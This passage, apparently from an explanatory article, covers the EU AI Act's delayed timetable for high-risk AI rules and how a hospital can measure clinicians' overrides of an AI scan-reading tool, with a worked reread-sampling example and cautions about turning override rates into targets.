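| Listed uses, such as policing, courts, migration and access to public services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

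Systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit some requirements, including Article 14, where product law gives at least equal protection. Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A hospital that waits for the law could use a diagnostic tool for almost two more years without any duty under Article 14.

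One amendment could help organisations that adapt general-purpose tools. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a high-risk triage system, the law treats the hospital as the system's supplier. The original supplier must then tell the hospital about the chatbot's known limitations and the ways it fails. But the original supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and the hospital may then not learn about these errors.

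### What to measure

An organisation can measure how its staff use a tool without waiting for the law to require it. It should start with how often staff dismiss something the tool flagged and how often they flag something the tool cleared. A single combined override rate can hide a large difference between the two.

Suppose a tool reads 10,000 scans, flags 1,000 and clears 9,000. Doctors dismiss 300 of the flags (30%) and find something on 45 of the cleared scans (0.5%). They disagree with the tool on about 3.5% of all scans, but the hospital can't tell from that rate whether any of these decisions were right. To find out, it has other radiologists reread a sample from each group without seeing the tool's output or the first doctor's decision.

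| Tool and doctor | Scans | Reread | Doctor wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged, doctor agreed | 700 | 100 | 20 | 140 |
| Tool flagged, doctor dismissed | 300 | 100 | 12 | 36 |
| Tool cleared, doctor agreed | 8,955 | 400 | 4 | 90 |
| Tool cleared, doctor found something | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

By these estimates, the tool raised about 404 false alarms, and the doctors dismissed 264 of them, a catch rate of 65%. It missed about 130 abnormalities, and the doctors found 40 of those, a catch rate of 31%. The doctors are much better at dismissing false alarms than at finding abnormalities the tool missed, so the hospital should focus its next training session on missed findings. It should also review the 36 correct flags that doctors dismissed, because these are cases of underreliance that would not appear in any incident report.

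The second catch rate is uncertain because it depends on only four errors in a sample of 400. The tool and doctor could both have missed from about 24 to 227 abnormalities among the scans they cleared, which puts the catch rate between 15% and 63%. The hospital can reread more of these scans or add planted test cases. The radiologists who reread them will make errors too, so doubtful cases need a later scan or a third opinion.

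None of these rates should become a target. A doctor who must override 5% of outputs will find 5% to override, whether or not those outputs are wrong. The number of error reports is a poor target for the same reason. Useful measures include the time from the first report of an error to a warning for every user, and the share of people who are told what happened after they reported an error.

The time allowed for each check is the easiest figure to obtain, and managers control it directly. If a hospital's AI tool produces 1,000 outputs a day and the written policy allows two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 33 hours. Two reviewers working seven and a half hours each can spend at most 54 seconds on each output, even without breaks. The hospital then has to hire more reviewers, send them fewer outputs, or admit that they don't have time to make the checks its policy describes.
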